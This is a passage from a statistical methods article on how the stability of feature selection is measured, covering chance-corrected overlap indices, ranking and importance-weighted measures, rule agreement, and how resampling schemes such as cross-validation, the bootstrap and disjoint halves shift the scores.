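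There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, ridge and ordinary regression keep nearly every feature in every fold, and the correlation between two full sets is undefined. Guidotti and Ruggieri do not explain how they score these pairs, but the reported values are close to 1, so they presumably count two full sets as perfect agreement. If they had scored these pairs as 0, ridge would have moved from the top of the ranking towards the bottom, even though the fitted models were the same. Second, when a filter runs first, ridge uses the features that the filter passes on, so the score measures the filter's stability.

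The lasso selects features, but its penalty stayed at the software's default of 1.0. In this software, a feature can enter the model only if its covariance with the prediction errors reaches the penalty. In a two-class problem with classes coded as consecutive integers, those errors have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the feature needs a standard deviation of at least 2. A yes-or-no variable never varies that much, though a sum of money easily can. Without rescaling, the lasso's choices may have depended largely on units of measurement, which are the same in every fold but have little to do with prediction.

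The linear models' F1 scores may also have been lower because these models treated class labels as numbers, including in three datasets with six, seven and 19 classes. Regression on such labels assumes that class 3 lies between classes 2 and 4, which is usually meaningless. Trees and rules don't make this assumption. The linear models' low scores could therefore have causes unrelated to their stability.

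Guidotti and Ruggieri also found that more stable models had a smaller gap between training and test F1. But the model types again differ in more than stability, since one of the two tree algorithms ran without a depth limit and such trees tend to overfit. Among the linear models, the correlation score rose with the proportion of features used, as expected if full feature sets count as perfect agreement.

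Ridge had a near-perfect score for the set of features it used, but a lower score than the lasso for how it ranked them. Guidotti and Ruggieri ranked the features by the size of their weights and measured how well the rankings agreed across folds. The lasso was generally more stable, which they attribute to its smaller number of features. Ridge has to rank every feature, including many with weights so close to zero that their order is nearly arbitrary.

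### Size effects that remain after correction

Correcting for chance removes the overlap that random selection would produce, but it does not make scores for models with different numbers of features comparable in every other respect.

Suppose five of 20 features predict the outcome equally well and the other 15 are noise. A ranking method always puts the five useful features ahead of the noise features, but orders each group randomly. The analyst keeps the top k features.

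| k | Expected overlap | Dice | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 11.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

At k = 3, each set contains three of the five useful features, chosen at random, so two sets share 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 features on average. At k = 10, each set contains all five useful features and a random five of the 15 noise features, so two sets share 5 + 5 × 5/15 = 6.67 on average. The corrected score is 3k/(20 − k) up to k = 5 and (20 − k)/(3k) for larger k.

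The data and the ranking method are the same in every row, yet the corrected score ranges from 0.11 to 1. It is highest when the cutoff falls between the useful features and the noise. When the cutoff falls inside either group, the choice between equally good features is arbitrary. Dice has the same peak, but it rises again as more noise features are selected. Its value at k = 10, where half of the features are noise, is higher than at k = 3, where all of them are useful.

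The corrected score at k = 3 reflects real variation in the selected sets. But if one team publishes three features and another publishes five, their scores of 0.53 and 1 differ only because they cut the list at different points. A low score at a small k can also occur when every selected feature is useful.

The peak is a good estimate of the number of useful features here only because the five are equally strong. If one were much stronger than the rest, the method would always rank it first, and the score would be 1 at k = 1 as well as at k = 5.

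### The number of candidate features

The corrected score depends on d as well as k. The five sets from the earlier hand example have three features each and a mean overlap of 2. Their score changes if the same sets come from a shorter or longer list of candidates:

| Candidates (d) | Overlap expected by chance | Dice | Nogueira score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
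| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding candidate features that the method never selects raises the score towards the Dice index. This is reasonable if the method could have selected them, because repeatedly avoiding 995 poor features is a form of consistency. It is less reasonable if the extra features are constant or the method could not have used them for some other reason, because an analyst could then raise the score by leaving them in the table.

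Researchers therefore need to state which features they count as candidates, especially when d is small. Bommert and colleagues reduced one dataset from 29,699 features to the 10,000 with the highest variance before they began. For two sets of 50 features with 25 in common, this changes the corrected score only from 0.499 to 0.497. With 14 features, a similar decision could change the score considerably. Guidotti and Ruggieri had to split categorical features into several yes-or-no columns for some of the algorithms, but they counted the original features. Counting the columns would have changed k and d, and therefore the score, even though the fitted models were the same.

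Kappa depends on prevalence, a problem known to statisticians. The Nogueira score has the same problem because it is Fleiss' kappa with resamples as raters. Suppose several doctors each detect 80% of ill patients and wrongly diagnose 5% of healthy ones, with independent errors. Kappa is 0.58 if 25% of the patients are ill but 0.33 if only 5% are, although the doctors are equally reliable in both cases.

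In feature selection, useful features take the place of the ill patients. A method that finds each useful feature 80% of the time and picks each noise feature 5% of the time has an expected score of 0.58 when five of 20 features are useful, and 0.33 when only one is. In the second case most of the selected features are noise, so the lower score describes the output correctly, but it does not show that the method has become worse at telling useful features from noise. For this reason, scores from datasets with different proportions of useful features are hard to compare, even after correction for chance.

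### Sets that vary in size

So far, each method has selected the same number of features on every resample. With the lasso, the number usually varies, particularly if the analyst retunes the penalty on each resample. This variation lowers the Nogueira score even when a method never replaces one feature with another.

For example, suppose a method chooses from 20 candidates and selects features 1 to 4 on half of the resamples and features 1 to 8 on the other half. With many resamples, the selection variances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The mean size is 6, so the variance expected by chance is 6 × (1 − 6/20) = 4.2, and the score is 1 − 1/4.2 = 0.76. A method that always selects six features, 1 to 4 and a random two of 5 to 8, also scores 0.76, because each feature's selection frequency is the same as before.

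The first method varies only in where it stops, while the second varies in which features it includes. Reporting the range of model sizes next to the score would distinguish the two. The range is not enough by itself, because two models can use the same number of features and still differ widely in which ones they use, as Guidotti and Ruggieri point out.

k, d and the spread of sizes often change together. In *Physiology-Informed Sparse Identification of Dynamic Crop Models*, Verburg, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) looked for short equations that describe how potato tubers gain weight. Their data came from a detailed crop simulator, run for five varieties over 12 growing seasons. In the simplest version, the candidate terms were products of four variables: temperature, potential evaporation, soil moisture and accumulated warmth. Allowing products of more variables lengthened the list of candidates.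 The team left out one season at a time, tuned the number of terms on the remaining 11, and computed the Jaccard index for all 66 pairs of resulting equations.

| Maximum factors per term | Candidate terms | Median terms selected | Median Jaccard | Prediction error (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1,826 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 1.00 | 494 |
| 3 | 35 | 9 | 0.556 | 499 |
| 4 | 70 | 9 | 0.636 | 513 |

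The median Jaccard index fell from 1.0 to 0.636 as the list of candidate terms grew from five to 70. Verburg and colleagues attribute this to correlations among the variables and their products, which allow different equations to describe the same growth. Chance overlap cannot be the main cause, even though random sets have an expected Jaccard index of 0.46 for three terms out of five and about 0.07 for nine out of 70. A median of 1.0 means that at least half of the pairs of sets were identical, and identical sets score 1 with or without a correction for chance.

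However, the decline was not steady, and differences in equation size may partly explain why. The team tried only ten sizes for each list of candidates, spaced about four terms apart when there were 35 candidates. A five-term equation and a nine-term equation that contains it have a Jaccard index of 5/9, or 0.556, which is the median in the third row. Two nine-term equations that share seven terms have an index of 7/11, or 0.636, the median in the last row. If the pairs at the median were of these kinds, the third row's lower figure came from a difference in length, while the last row's came from exchanged terms.

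Two other versions added leaf area as a variable, which doubled the number of candidates. In one, the median Jaccard index went from 0.33 to 0.64, then 0.68, then 0.46 as the products became more complex. In the other, it went from 0.25 to 1.00, then 0.88, then 0.46. So a longer list of candidates does not always make selection less stable, although both versions were less stable with 140 candidates than with 70.

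The simplest equations also show that a poor model can have a perfect median score. With five candidates the prediction error was almost four times as large as with 15, although the median Jaccard index was 1.0 in both cases. Verburg and colleagues also measured how much the growth rates from models fitted to different seasons differed, relative to how much the rate varied over a season. This relative difference was 0.21 with five candidates and 0.11 with 70, even though the equations' terms were more consistent with five.

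### Comparing methods at the same size

The simplest remedy is to compare methods that select the same number of features, k. If they also choose from the same candidates, the Nogueira score and the average Dice index always rank them the same way. A filter can return any number of features. With the lasso, the analyst can adjust the penalty on each resample until k features remain, or as close to k as possible.

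Comparing methods at a single value of k can still be misleading. Suppose that, in the example with five useful features and 15 noise features, a second method always lists the useful ones in the same order. At k = 5 both methods score 1, but at k = 3 the second method still scores 1 while the first scores 0.53.

Plotting the corrected score over the whole range of k avoids having to choose a single k. Kuncheva did this for a spam-detection dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. Ten runs of a method that adds one feature at a time all began with the frequency of the dollar sign. The score dropped after that first feature, but the runs were fairly consistent again towards the end because they added the same features last, such as the frequencies of "you" and "your". A high score at large k can thus identify features that the method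 consistently ranks as unhelpful. *Model Stability Analysis*, part of the Predomics software package for finding sparse models, also computes its stability indices separately for each model size.

The right-hand end of such a plot needs care because the score depends on only a few omitted features when k is close to d. The curve should stop before k = d, where the score is undefined.

The plot can also help with choosing k. Kuncheva suggested keeping only the sizes whose index exceeds a threshold and then taking the one with the lowest error, but did not test this rule. Anyone who uses it should compute the final score on new data, because a size chosen for its high score tends to look more stable than it is.

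Some methods determine the number of features themselves, so they provide only one point on the plot. One example is a decision tree grown to full depth, which may also test more features as the training set grows. For these methods, the score should be reported with the mean and range of k and the value of d, so that readers can work out how much overlap to expect by chance.

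## How agreement between rankings, weights and rules is scored

A feature set does not include how much each feature matters, so a gene with a weight barely above zero counts as much as the gene behind most of the predictions. In one experiment in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021), 30 linear models used 20 features each. The 15 most frequently selected features carried only about a quarter of the total weight, so the predictions depended mainly on features that changed from model to model. The Nogueira score, which ignores these weights, was still 0.72.

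### Agreement between rankings

Suppose a method ranks six features, from most to least important, on three resamples:

- Run 1: A, B, C, D, E, F
- Run 2: B, A, D, C, E, F
- Run 3: A, B, D, C, F, E

Runs 2 and 3 each differ from run 1 by two swaps of neighbouring features. Run 2 has a different feature in first place, while run 3 has the same first two features as run 1. Four common measures compare such rankings:

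- *Spearman correlation* is 1 − 6Σδ² / (d(d² − 1)), where δ is the number of places a feature moves and d is the number of features. Four features move by one place, which gives 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.
- *Kendall correlation* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Of the 15 pairs, 13 keep their order, which gives (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.
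- *Top-K Jaccard* is the Jaccard index of the first K features in each ranking. With K = 3, the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} share two of four features, which gives 0.50.
- *Average overlap* takes the proportion of features that the two lists share at each depth from 1 to K, and averages these proportions. For runs 1 and 2 the proportions are 0, 1 and 2/3, with an average of 0.56. For runs 1 and 3 they are 1, 1 and 2/3, with an average of 0.89.

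| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average overlap, K = 3 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Only average overlap distinguishes the two cases. It gives the most weight to the top of the list because the feature ranked first counts at every depth, while the feature ranked Kth counts only at depth K.

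Top-K Jaccard and average overlap require correction for chance, but Spearman and Kendall correlations don't, because they already average 0 for random rankings and equal 1 for identical ones. Two random rankings of d features share, on average, a proportion j/d of their first j features, so their expected average overlap is (K + 1)/(2d). After correction, the two average overlaps in the example are 0.33 and 0.83. Gan and colleagues call average overlap "Adjusted Overlap", but their formula doesn't adjust for chance.

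Full rankings have a different weakness when most features are irrelevant. Features the lasso leaves out all tie at a weight of zero. If the software breaks ties by column order, thousands of unused features appear in the same order every time, which raises the correlation between rankings.

### A score based on probabilities

Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, propose a single measure for full rankings, ranked top-k lists and unranked sets. It first turns each ranking into a set of probabilities. In a full ranking of d features, the feature in place r receives

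p(r) = (1 + 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/d) / (2d)

With six features, the first receives 0.29 and the last 0.10. For a top-k list, k replaces d in the formula and features outside the list receive 0. For an unranked set, each selected feature receives 1/k.

The next step measures how far the M runs depart from their average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = (1/M) Σ Σ p log(p / p̄)

The sums run over all runs and features, and p̄ is a feature's mean probability. The score is 1 − D/D*, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical. D* is the value D would take if every feature had the same mean probability, 1/d.

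Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell tested the new score for ranked lists on simulated lists of the top 600 out of 2,000 features, with about 350 features in common. The score was lower when the disagreements lay near the top of the lists, while Kuncheva's index was the same wherever they lay. When all lists contained the same 600 features in random order, the new score was slightly above 0.90.

The score is less sensitive to order when the lists are short compared with the number of candidates, because D* grows with log(d/k) while the divergence due to order hardly changes. A method that always selects the same ten features out of 10,000 but orders them at random would score about 0.99 over many runs.

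The correction for chance also fails when there are few runs. If M unranked lists have no feature in common, D equals log M and the score is 1 − log M / log(d/k). When each list contains ten of 10,000 features, two such lists score 0.90 and 100 score 0.33. This failure did not appear in the simulations because they used 100 runs and a d/k of only 3.3.

### Importance rankings on real data

Gan and colleagues compared 20 ways of measuring feature importance on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. For the lasso, ridge regression and linear support vector machines, they ranked features by the size of their weights. For decision trees, random forests and boosted trees (XGBoost), they used how much splits on each feature improved the fit. For neural networks, they used six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and saliency maps. They also used two methods that work with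 any model: Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled.

They repeated each analysis on 100 random selections of 70% of the rows. Their main results use average overlap for the top ten features. Some results for large datasets are missing because they stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for one repeat.

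Stability was often low and depended heavily on the dataset, and no method was the most stable on every dataset. Logistic ridge regression scored 0.81 on tumour data with 13,244 genes but 0.22 on a DNA dataset, where permutation importance for a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method scored below 0.3. The random forest's two importance measures were the most stable on average in both classification and regression, while Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable.

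Different methods also disagreed with each other on the same training set. In classification, most pairs of methods had an average overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. Linear support vector machines and logistic ridge regression made the same prediction in 92% of cases, but their top-ten rankings had an average overlap of 0.34.

As noted earlier, accuracy had almost no link with stability, and the slope was significant in only two datasets for each kind of task. However, the tests within datasets had little statistical power. The default analysis covers 13 importance measures but only six kinds of model, so each dataset has only six different accuracy values. With so few values and a correction for multiple testing, only a strong relationship would have been significant.

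Gan and colleagues found that stability scores rose with K, the number of top features compared. They consider this natural because longer lists include "more noise features". Chance overlap does rise with K, but how much it matters depends on the number of candidate features. On the wine dataset, which has 13 features, two random rankings have an expected average overlap of 0.42 for K = 10. On the tumour data, the expected value is only 0.0004 for K = 10 and about 0.001 for K = 30.

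The example from the previous section, with five equally useful features ranked above noise and random order within each group, separates the two effects:

| K | Chance level, 20 candidates | Average overlap, 20 candidates | Average overlap, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Most of the score's rise with K happens before the lists include any noise features. Equally useful features often swap ranks near the top, and a longer list captures more of them whatever their order. Beyond K = 5, noise features keep raising the score slowly if there are 20 candidates, but eventually lower it if there are 10,000. Noise can therefore explain a rising score only in datasets with few features. In high-dimensional data, swaps among the useful features are a more likely cause.

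Chance overlap also complicates the finding that rankings were more stable in regression than in classification. Gan and colleagues single out four mid-sized regression datasets with higher scores. Two of them have 13 features and a third has seven, fewer than the ten features they compare. The scores stay high after correcting for chance, though. A typical score of 0.9 on the wine data becomes 0.83, close to ridge regression's 0.81 on the tumour data.

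### Weights

Two runs can produce the same ranking with very different weights. Weights are usually compared by their Pearson correlation, which is 1 whenever one list is a rescaled copy of the other. Large weights affect the correlation disproportionately, because each feature contributes roughly in proportion to the square of its weight.

The importance-weighted measure of Hamer and Dupont instead extends Kuncheva's index. For a linear model whose features have been put on the same scale, a feature's importance is its share of the total absolute weight. For other classifiers, they calculate how much a feature would have to change to reverse a prediction, and treat features that need only a small change as important. The score then follows in four steps:

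1. Rescale the importances in each run so that they add up to k̄, the mean model size.
2. For each pair of runs, take the smaller of the two importances of every shared feature and add these up. This is the weighted overlap.
3. Calculate the overlap expected by chance. Pair every selected feature in one run with every selected feature in the other, add up the smaller importance in each pair, and divide by d.
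4. Average both quantities over all pairs of runs, and compute (overlap − chance) / (k̄ − chance).

For example, suppose two runs each select three of ten features, and in each run one feature has 80% of the weight and the other two have 10% each. After rescaling, the importances are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the chance overlap is 0.48. If the runs differ only in one minor feature, the weighted overlap is 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 and the score is (2.7 − 0.48) / (3 − 0.48) = 0.88. If they differ only in the dominant feature, the overlap is 0.6 and the score is 0.05. The Nogueira score is 0.52 in both cases because the runs share two of their three features.

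The measure is 1 only when every feature has the same importance in every run, and it averages 0 under random selection. It equals Kuncheva's index if all selected features have equal importance and the model size is fixed. Unlike the set-based scores, it works for methods that keep every feature, such as ridge regression, unless all importances are equal.

Hamer and Dupont compare the measures on several patterns, each with 20 features per run and a very large number of candidates:

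| Pattern over 30 runs | Nogueira score | Importance-weighted | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, similar weights | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Same features, unstable weights | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Most frequent features have little weight | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 15 fixed features share half the weight, 5 new ones the rest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, three quarters of the features and half of the weight are stable, and the first two scores reflect this directly. The Pearson correlation is lower because each of the five changing features has three times the weight of a stable one, and so nine times the influence.

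Taking weights into account did not make the lasso look much more stable. Across 11 datasets, its importance-weighted score was higher than its Nogueira score on three, lower on seven and equal on one. The lasso tends to give frequently selected features more weight, which raises the importance-weighted score, but the weights vary, which lowers it. The Pearson correlation was higher than the Nogueira score on all 11 datasets.

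The choice of measure mattered more when Hamer and Dupont tuned models for both accuracy and stability. Their method could force some features into every model. On prostate cancer data, maximising the Nogueira score favoured models in which the recurring features had little influence on predictions. At one reasonable trade-off between the two goals, the model chosen with the Nogueira score was 88.9% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the model chosen with the importance-weighted score.

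However, an analyst can raise the importance-weighted score without changing which features a method selects. When Hamer and Dupont increased the penalty on the final model's weights, the weights became more even across runs and the score rose. Accuracy also rose at first, but eventually fell. The score therefore depends on the final model as well as the selection, and reporting it next to the Nogueira score helps separate the two effects.

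### Rules and trees

Two trees can test the same features but apply different rules. For example, one may classify patients over 50 as high-risk, and the other only patients over 70. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) detects such differences by comparing whole rules, using the Dice index with rules in place of features.

Two rules match if they use the same features, cut points and directions. With continuous measurements, cut points from independent samples would almost never be equal, so nearly every score would be 0. Bénard and colleagues therefore allow cuts only at the nine values that divide a feature's data into tenths. Matching is still strict, because two rules that cut at neighbouring values count as different even though they treat nine rows in ten alike.

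SIRUS condenses a random forest into a short list of rules. It grows thousands of randomised trees, keeps the rules that appear in more than a certain share of them, removes redundant ones and averages the rest. It adds trees until a second run on the same data would be expected to reproduce 95% of the rules. For predicting survival on the Titanic, it produced seven rules, five or six of which recurred between two cross-validation folds.

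Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with six other methods on 19 public datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. Of these six, CART is a standard decision-tree algorithm, and RIPPER builds rules one at a time. CBA and BRL start from frequent combinations of feature values, while RuleFit and Node harvest extract rules from many trees. The medians here come from the results for individual datasets, and a rank of 1 is best.

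| Method | Median number of rules | Median stability | Lowest stability | Average stability rank | Average error rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| BRL (18 datasets) | 4 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| CBA | 25 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| CART | 9 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| RuleFit | 20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
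| RIPPER | 4 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

BRL matched SIRUS's median stability with a quarter as many rules, but it was less accurate and much less stable on some datasets. RuleFit was the most accurate and among the least stable. SIRUS's main advantage is that it was nearly as accurate as the best methods and never very unstable. Bénard and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, its stability approaches 1 as the training set grows.

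The Dice index does not correct for chance overlap, but this matters less for rules than for features because there are many more possible rules. A dataset with 60 continuous features allows 540 single-condition rules, and far more with two conditions. Chance overlap is a greater concern for the smallest dataset, which has three features and so at most 27 single-condition rules.

Exact matching is one option among several. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses loose and strict criteria to test a new type of model, CALM. A CALM reads each feature's contribution from a curve and adds up the contributions. Some features have several curves, and a small tree selects one based on the other features. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off.

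The researchers refitted CALM on the five training sets of a five-fold cross-validation for each of 24 datasets, which have 376 features in total. The loosest criterion for agreement compares only whether a feature has more than one curve. A stricter one also compares which other feature its tree tests first, and the strictest requires the whole tree to test the same features. All five refits agreed for 77% of features on the loosest criterion and 71% on the strictest. At least four agreed for 90% and 81%, respectively. On bootstrap resamples, agreement was one to three percentage points lower.

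These percentages probably overstate the stability of the trees, because a feature that never has a tree counts as agreeing on all three criteria. The models contained on average fewer than seven interactions per dataset, and every tree needs at least one, so at most about 43% of features had a tree in a typical fit. If 15% of features had one in all five refits, the six-point drop from 77% to 71% would mean that the tree's structure changed for 40% of them. A chance-corrected score would be more informative, and the Nogueira score could be used for the loosest criterion, with "has a tree" in place of "selected".

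None of the three criteria uses cut points, which the study examined separately. Among the 88 rules that recurred in at least three folds, the cut point typically varied by 0.08 standard deviations of the feature. For these rules, requiring finely divided cut points to match exactly would have counted some trivial differences as disagreement.

### Explanations of one fixed model

An explanation tool that uses random numbers adds its own variation to the variation caused by changes in the model. For example, SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by replacing other features with values from a sample of background rows, so a new sample can change the estimate.

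Hwang and colleagues varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed in separate experiments. They drew a new background sample of 100 rows for each explainer seed. Each experiment used five seeds, giving ten pairs of explanations per case. They tested five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes.

Neither experiment changed the training rows. Studies that do, such as the one by Gan and colleagues, can include all three sources of variation. Some of the instability Gan and colleagues report for Shapley values may therefore come from the estimation, although they sum the values over many cases, which should average out part of the noise. To separate the effects, an analyst can rerun the tool several times on each fitted model. If explanations of the same model agree no better than explanations of models from different resamples,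 the tool accounts for most of the instability, and enlarging the background sample would help more than adding training data.

The measure also affects how serious the tool's variation appears. Hwang and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between two lists of SHAP values could be small even when the top features changed. This happens when several features have similar values, so a small error reverses their order. They therefore simulated random disturbances of a common ranking to provide a reference level for their rank measures.

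In their example of a refused loan, two runs had none of their top three features in common. The dataset had 16 features, and two random sets of three out of 16 have nothing in common 51% of the time, so the runs agreed no better than random lists often do. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

A tool can be more consistent without being more accurate. Summarising the background rows by a few cluster centres made SHAP's results vary less from run to run. But the results could differ considerably from those based on all the training rows, because the cluster centres represent a different background population.

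Agreement is harder to score for sparse autoencoders because their "features" are learned directions in a network's internal activity, not input variables. These directions don't have fixed names as input variables do, so researchers have to match them by similarity before counting how many recur. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found across random seeds therefore depends on how close a match has to be. Dictionary size also matters, because a larger dictionary can use several units to represent what a smaller one represents with one. Such percentages are comparable between autoencoders only if the matching rule is the same and the dictionary sizes are similar.

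## How the choice of resampling affects the score

The same method can look stable under one resampling scheme and unstable under another, mainly because the schemes differ in how many rows two training sets share.

### Five resampling schemes

Researchers commonly turn a dataset of n rows into new training sets in one of five ways:

- *Ten-fold cross-validation* divides the rows into ten equal parts and leaves out one part at a time. Each training set has 0.9n rows. Any two of them share 0.8n rows, which is 8/9 of each.
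- *Repeated 80/20 splits* draw 80% of the rows at random for training and keep the rest for testing. Two training sets share 80% of their rows on average.
- *Random half-samples* draw half of the rows each time. Two of them share half of their rows on average.
- *Disjoint halves* come from splitting the rows in two and running the method on each half. The halves have no rows in common. Repeating the split at random gives more comparisons.
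- *Bootstrap samples* draw n rows with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. All n draws miss a given row with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct rows, and about 63% of those also appear in any other bootstrap sample.

### How much variation each scheme shows

The effect of shared rows is easiest to calculate for a mean. Let m be the number of rows in each training set, f the fraction that two sets share, and σ² the variance of a single row. When we subtract one mean from the other, the shared rows cancel out. That leaves m(1 − f) rows in each set, each with a weight of 1/m, so

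variance of the difference = (2σ²/m) × (1 − f)

The difference between the means of two fresh samples of n rows has variance 2σ²/n. For two subsamples of m rows that share a fraction f of their rows, the variance is 2σ²(1 − f)/m. Dividing this by 2σ²/n gives (n/m)(1 − f), the share of the variation between fresh samples that the subsampling scheme reproduces. The bootstrap needs a separate calculation because it duplicates rows. Each bootstrap mean varies independently around the mean of the original data with a variance of about σ²/n, so the difference between two has a variance of about 2σ²/n.

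| Scheme | Rows per training set | Shared rows | Variance relative to two fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.9n | 8/9 | 0.12 |
| 80/20 splits | 0.8n | 80% | 0.25 |
| Random half-samples | 0.5n | 50% | 1 |
| Bootstrap | n (0.63n distinct) | 63% of distinct rows | about 1 |
| Disjoint halves | 0.5n | none | 2 |

Ten-fold cross-validation shows only about an eighth of the variance between fresh samples. Random half-samples show the right amount because halving the number of rows doubles the variance, and sharing half of those rows brings it back down. Disjoint halves show twice the right amount because they are just as small but share no rows.

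In their breast cancer reanalysis, Michiels and colleagues drew 78 of 97 patients each time, which gives a ratio of 0.24. If gene rankings behave even roughly like means, lists from entirely new patients would have differed even more than the lists they found.

These ratios describe the variance of a mean, so they are only a rough guide to the stability of feature selection. In the study of CALM models, switching from five-fold cross-validation to the bootstrap would have roughly tripled the variance of a mean, but agreement fell by only one to three percentage points. Extra variation has little effect on agreement when most decisions to keep or drop a feature are clear-cut.

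### A choice between two equal features

The ratios can also fail in the other direction. Suppose two features predict the outcome equally well in the population, and a method picks whichever has the higher correlation with the outcome in its training set. On fresh samples, the method is equally likely to pick either feature, so two runs agree half the time and the chance-corrected score is 0.

In any one dataset, one of the features has a small lead by luck, and that feature tends to lead in the resamples too. If the leads are roughly normally distributed, two runs agree with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the leads in the two training sets. When the analyst draws rows without replacement, ρ equals the fraction of rows the two sets share. For the bootstrap, ρ is 0.5, because half of the variance in each lead comes from the original dataset and half from the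 resampling.

| Scheme | ρ | Agreement | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 80/20 splits | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Random half-samples or bootstrap | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Disjoint halves | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fresh samples | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Half-samples and the bootstrap give the right variance for a mean, but they overstate how consistently features are selected. Two resamples share the chance errors of the dataset they were drawn from. These errors cancel when one resample's mean is subtracted from the other's, but they still affect which feature ranks first, so both resamples tend to select a feature that leads by chance.

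If the rows of a dataset are independent, two disjoint halves are as unrelated as two fresh samples of n/2 rows, so their average agreement correctly estimates any selection method's stability at n/2 rows. It will underestimate stability at n rows if the method becomes more stable with more data.

### Overlap in gene-expression studies

Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, tested how overlap between patient samples affects agreement between the genes selected from them. They applied 32 methods, each selecting 100 genes, to four breast cancer datasets with 125 to 286 patients and 12,065 genes. They compared gene lists from pairs of subsets with 80% of their patients in common, from disjoint halves, and from separate datasets. Two random lists would share less than one gene on average, so chance agreement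 is negligible.

Feature lists from disjoint halves of a dataset agreed about as well as lists from separate datasets, but pairs of subsets that shared 80% of their patients made selection look more stable than it was. The number of patients cannot explain the difference, because the separate datasets were used whole and so were larger than the subsets drawn from them.

Overlap also affected the comparison between methods. SVM-RFE repeatedly drops the genes that contribute least to a linear classifier. Combining its gene lists from 50 bootstrap samples seemed to make it more stable when the training sets shared 80% of their patients. The benefit disappeared when the training sets were disjoint halves or came from separate datasets, so an analyst who used only overlapping training sets would have wrongly expected combining the lists to improve stability with new patients.

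Haury and colleagues conclude that gene lists are unstable mainly because studies have too few patients, not because cohorts and laboratory protocols differ. Agreement was similar between disjoint halves of a dataset and between separate datasets, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks, because the separate datasets had twice as many patients as the halves. The extra patients should raise agreement, and any differences between cohorts could have lowered it again. For the t-test alone, they also compared the two settings at equal training set sizes. Agreement was similar for very small sets but grew faster with size within a dataset than between datasets, so differences between cohorts may well matter more in larger studies.

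With random subsets, the number of shared rows varies from pair to pair. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, devised a procedure that makes training sets of equal size, any two of which differ by exactly p patients. They raised p from 1 to 20 on seven gene-expression datasets with 101 to 289 patients and 12,620 to 54,675 genes. Three of their four classifiers were linear models with the lasso's penalty: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a classifier of their own. The fourth was a random forest, and they kept the genes whose importance in it exceeded a threshold. For the main comparison, they adjusted the classifiers to select similar numbers of genes, between 20 and 60 depending on the dataset.

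Stability fell as p increased in all 28 combinations of dataset and classifier, most steeply when p was small. Replacing even one patient could change the selected genes. Accuracy and the number of selected genes hardly changed.

The example with two equal features shows why the first few replacements matter so much. In a training set of 100 patients, replacing one patient changes which feature ranks first 4.5% of the time. Replacing 20 changes it 20% of the time, which is less than five times as often. Near-ties are common among thousands of genes, and replacing even one patient can reverse some of them.

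Averaged over all values of p, logistic regression scored between 0.70 and 0.95 on the seven datasets, and the random forest scored between 0.23 and 0.51. These figures are harder to interpret because the same p disturbs a small dataset more. For example, replacing 20 patients changes at least 24% of the training set in the throat cancer data, but may change as little as 7% in the breast cancer data. The forest also had only 100 trees for up to 54,675 genes, so some of its instability may come from randomness in its training. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk fixed the forest's seed, but this does not remove that source of instability, because the same random numbers can have different effects once a row changes.

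### Samples from a single pool

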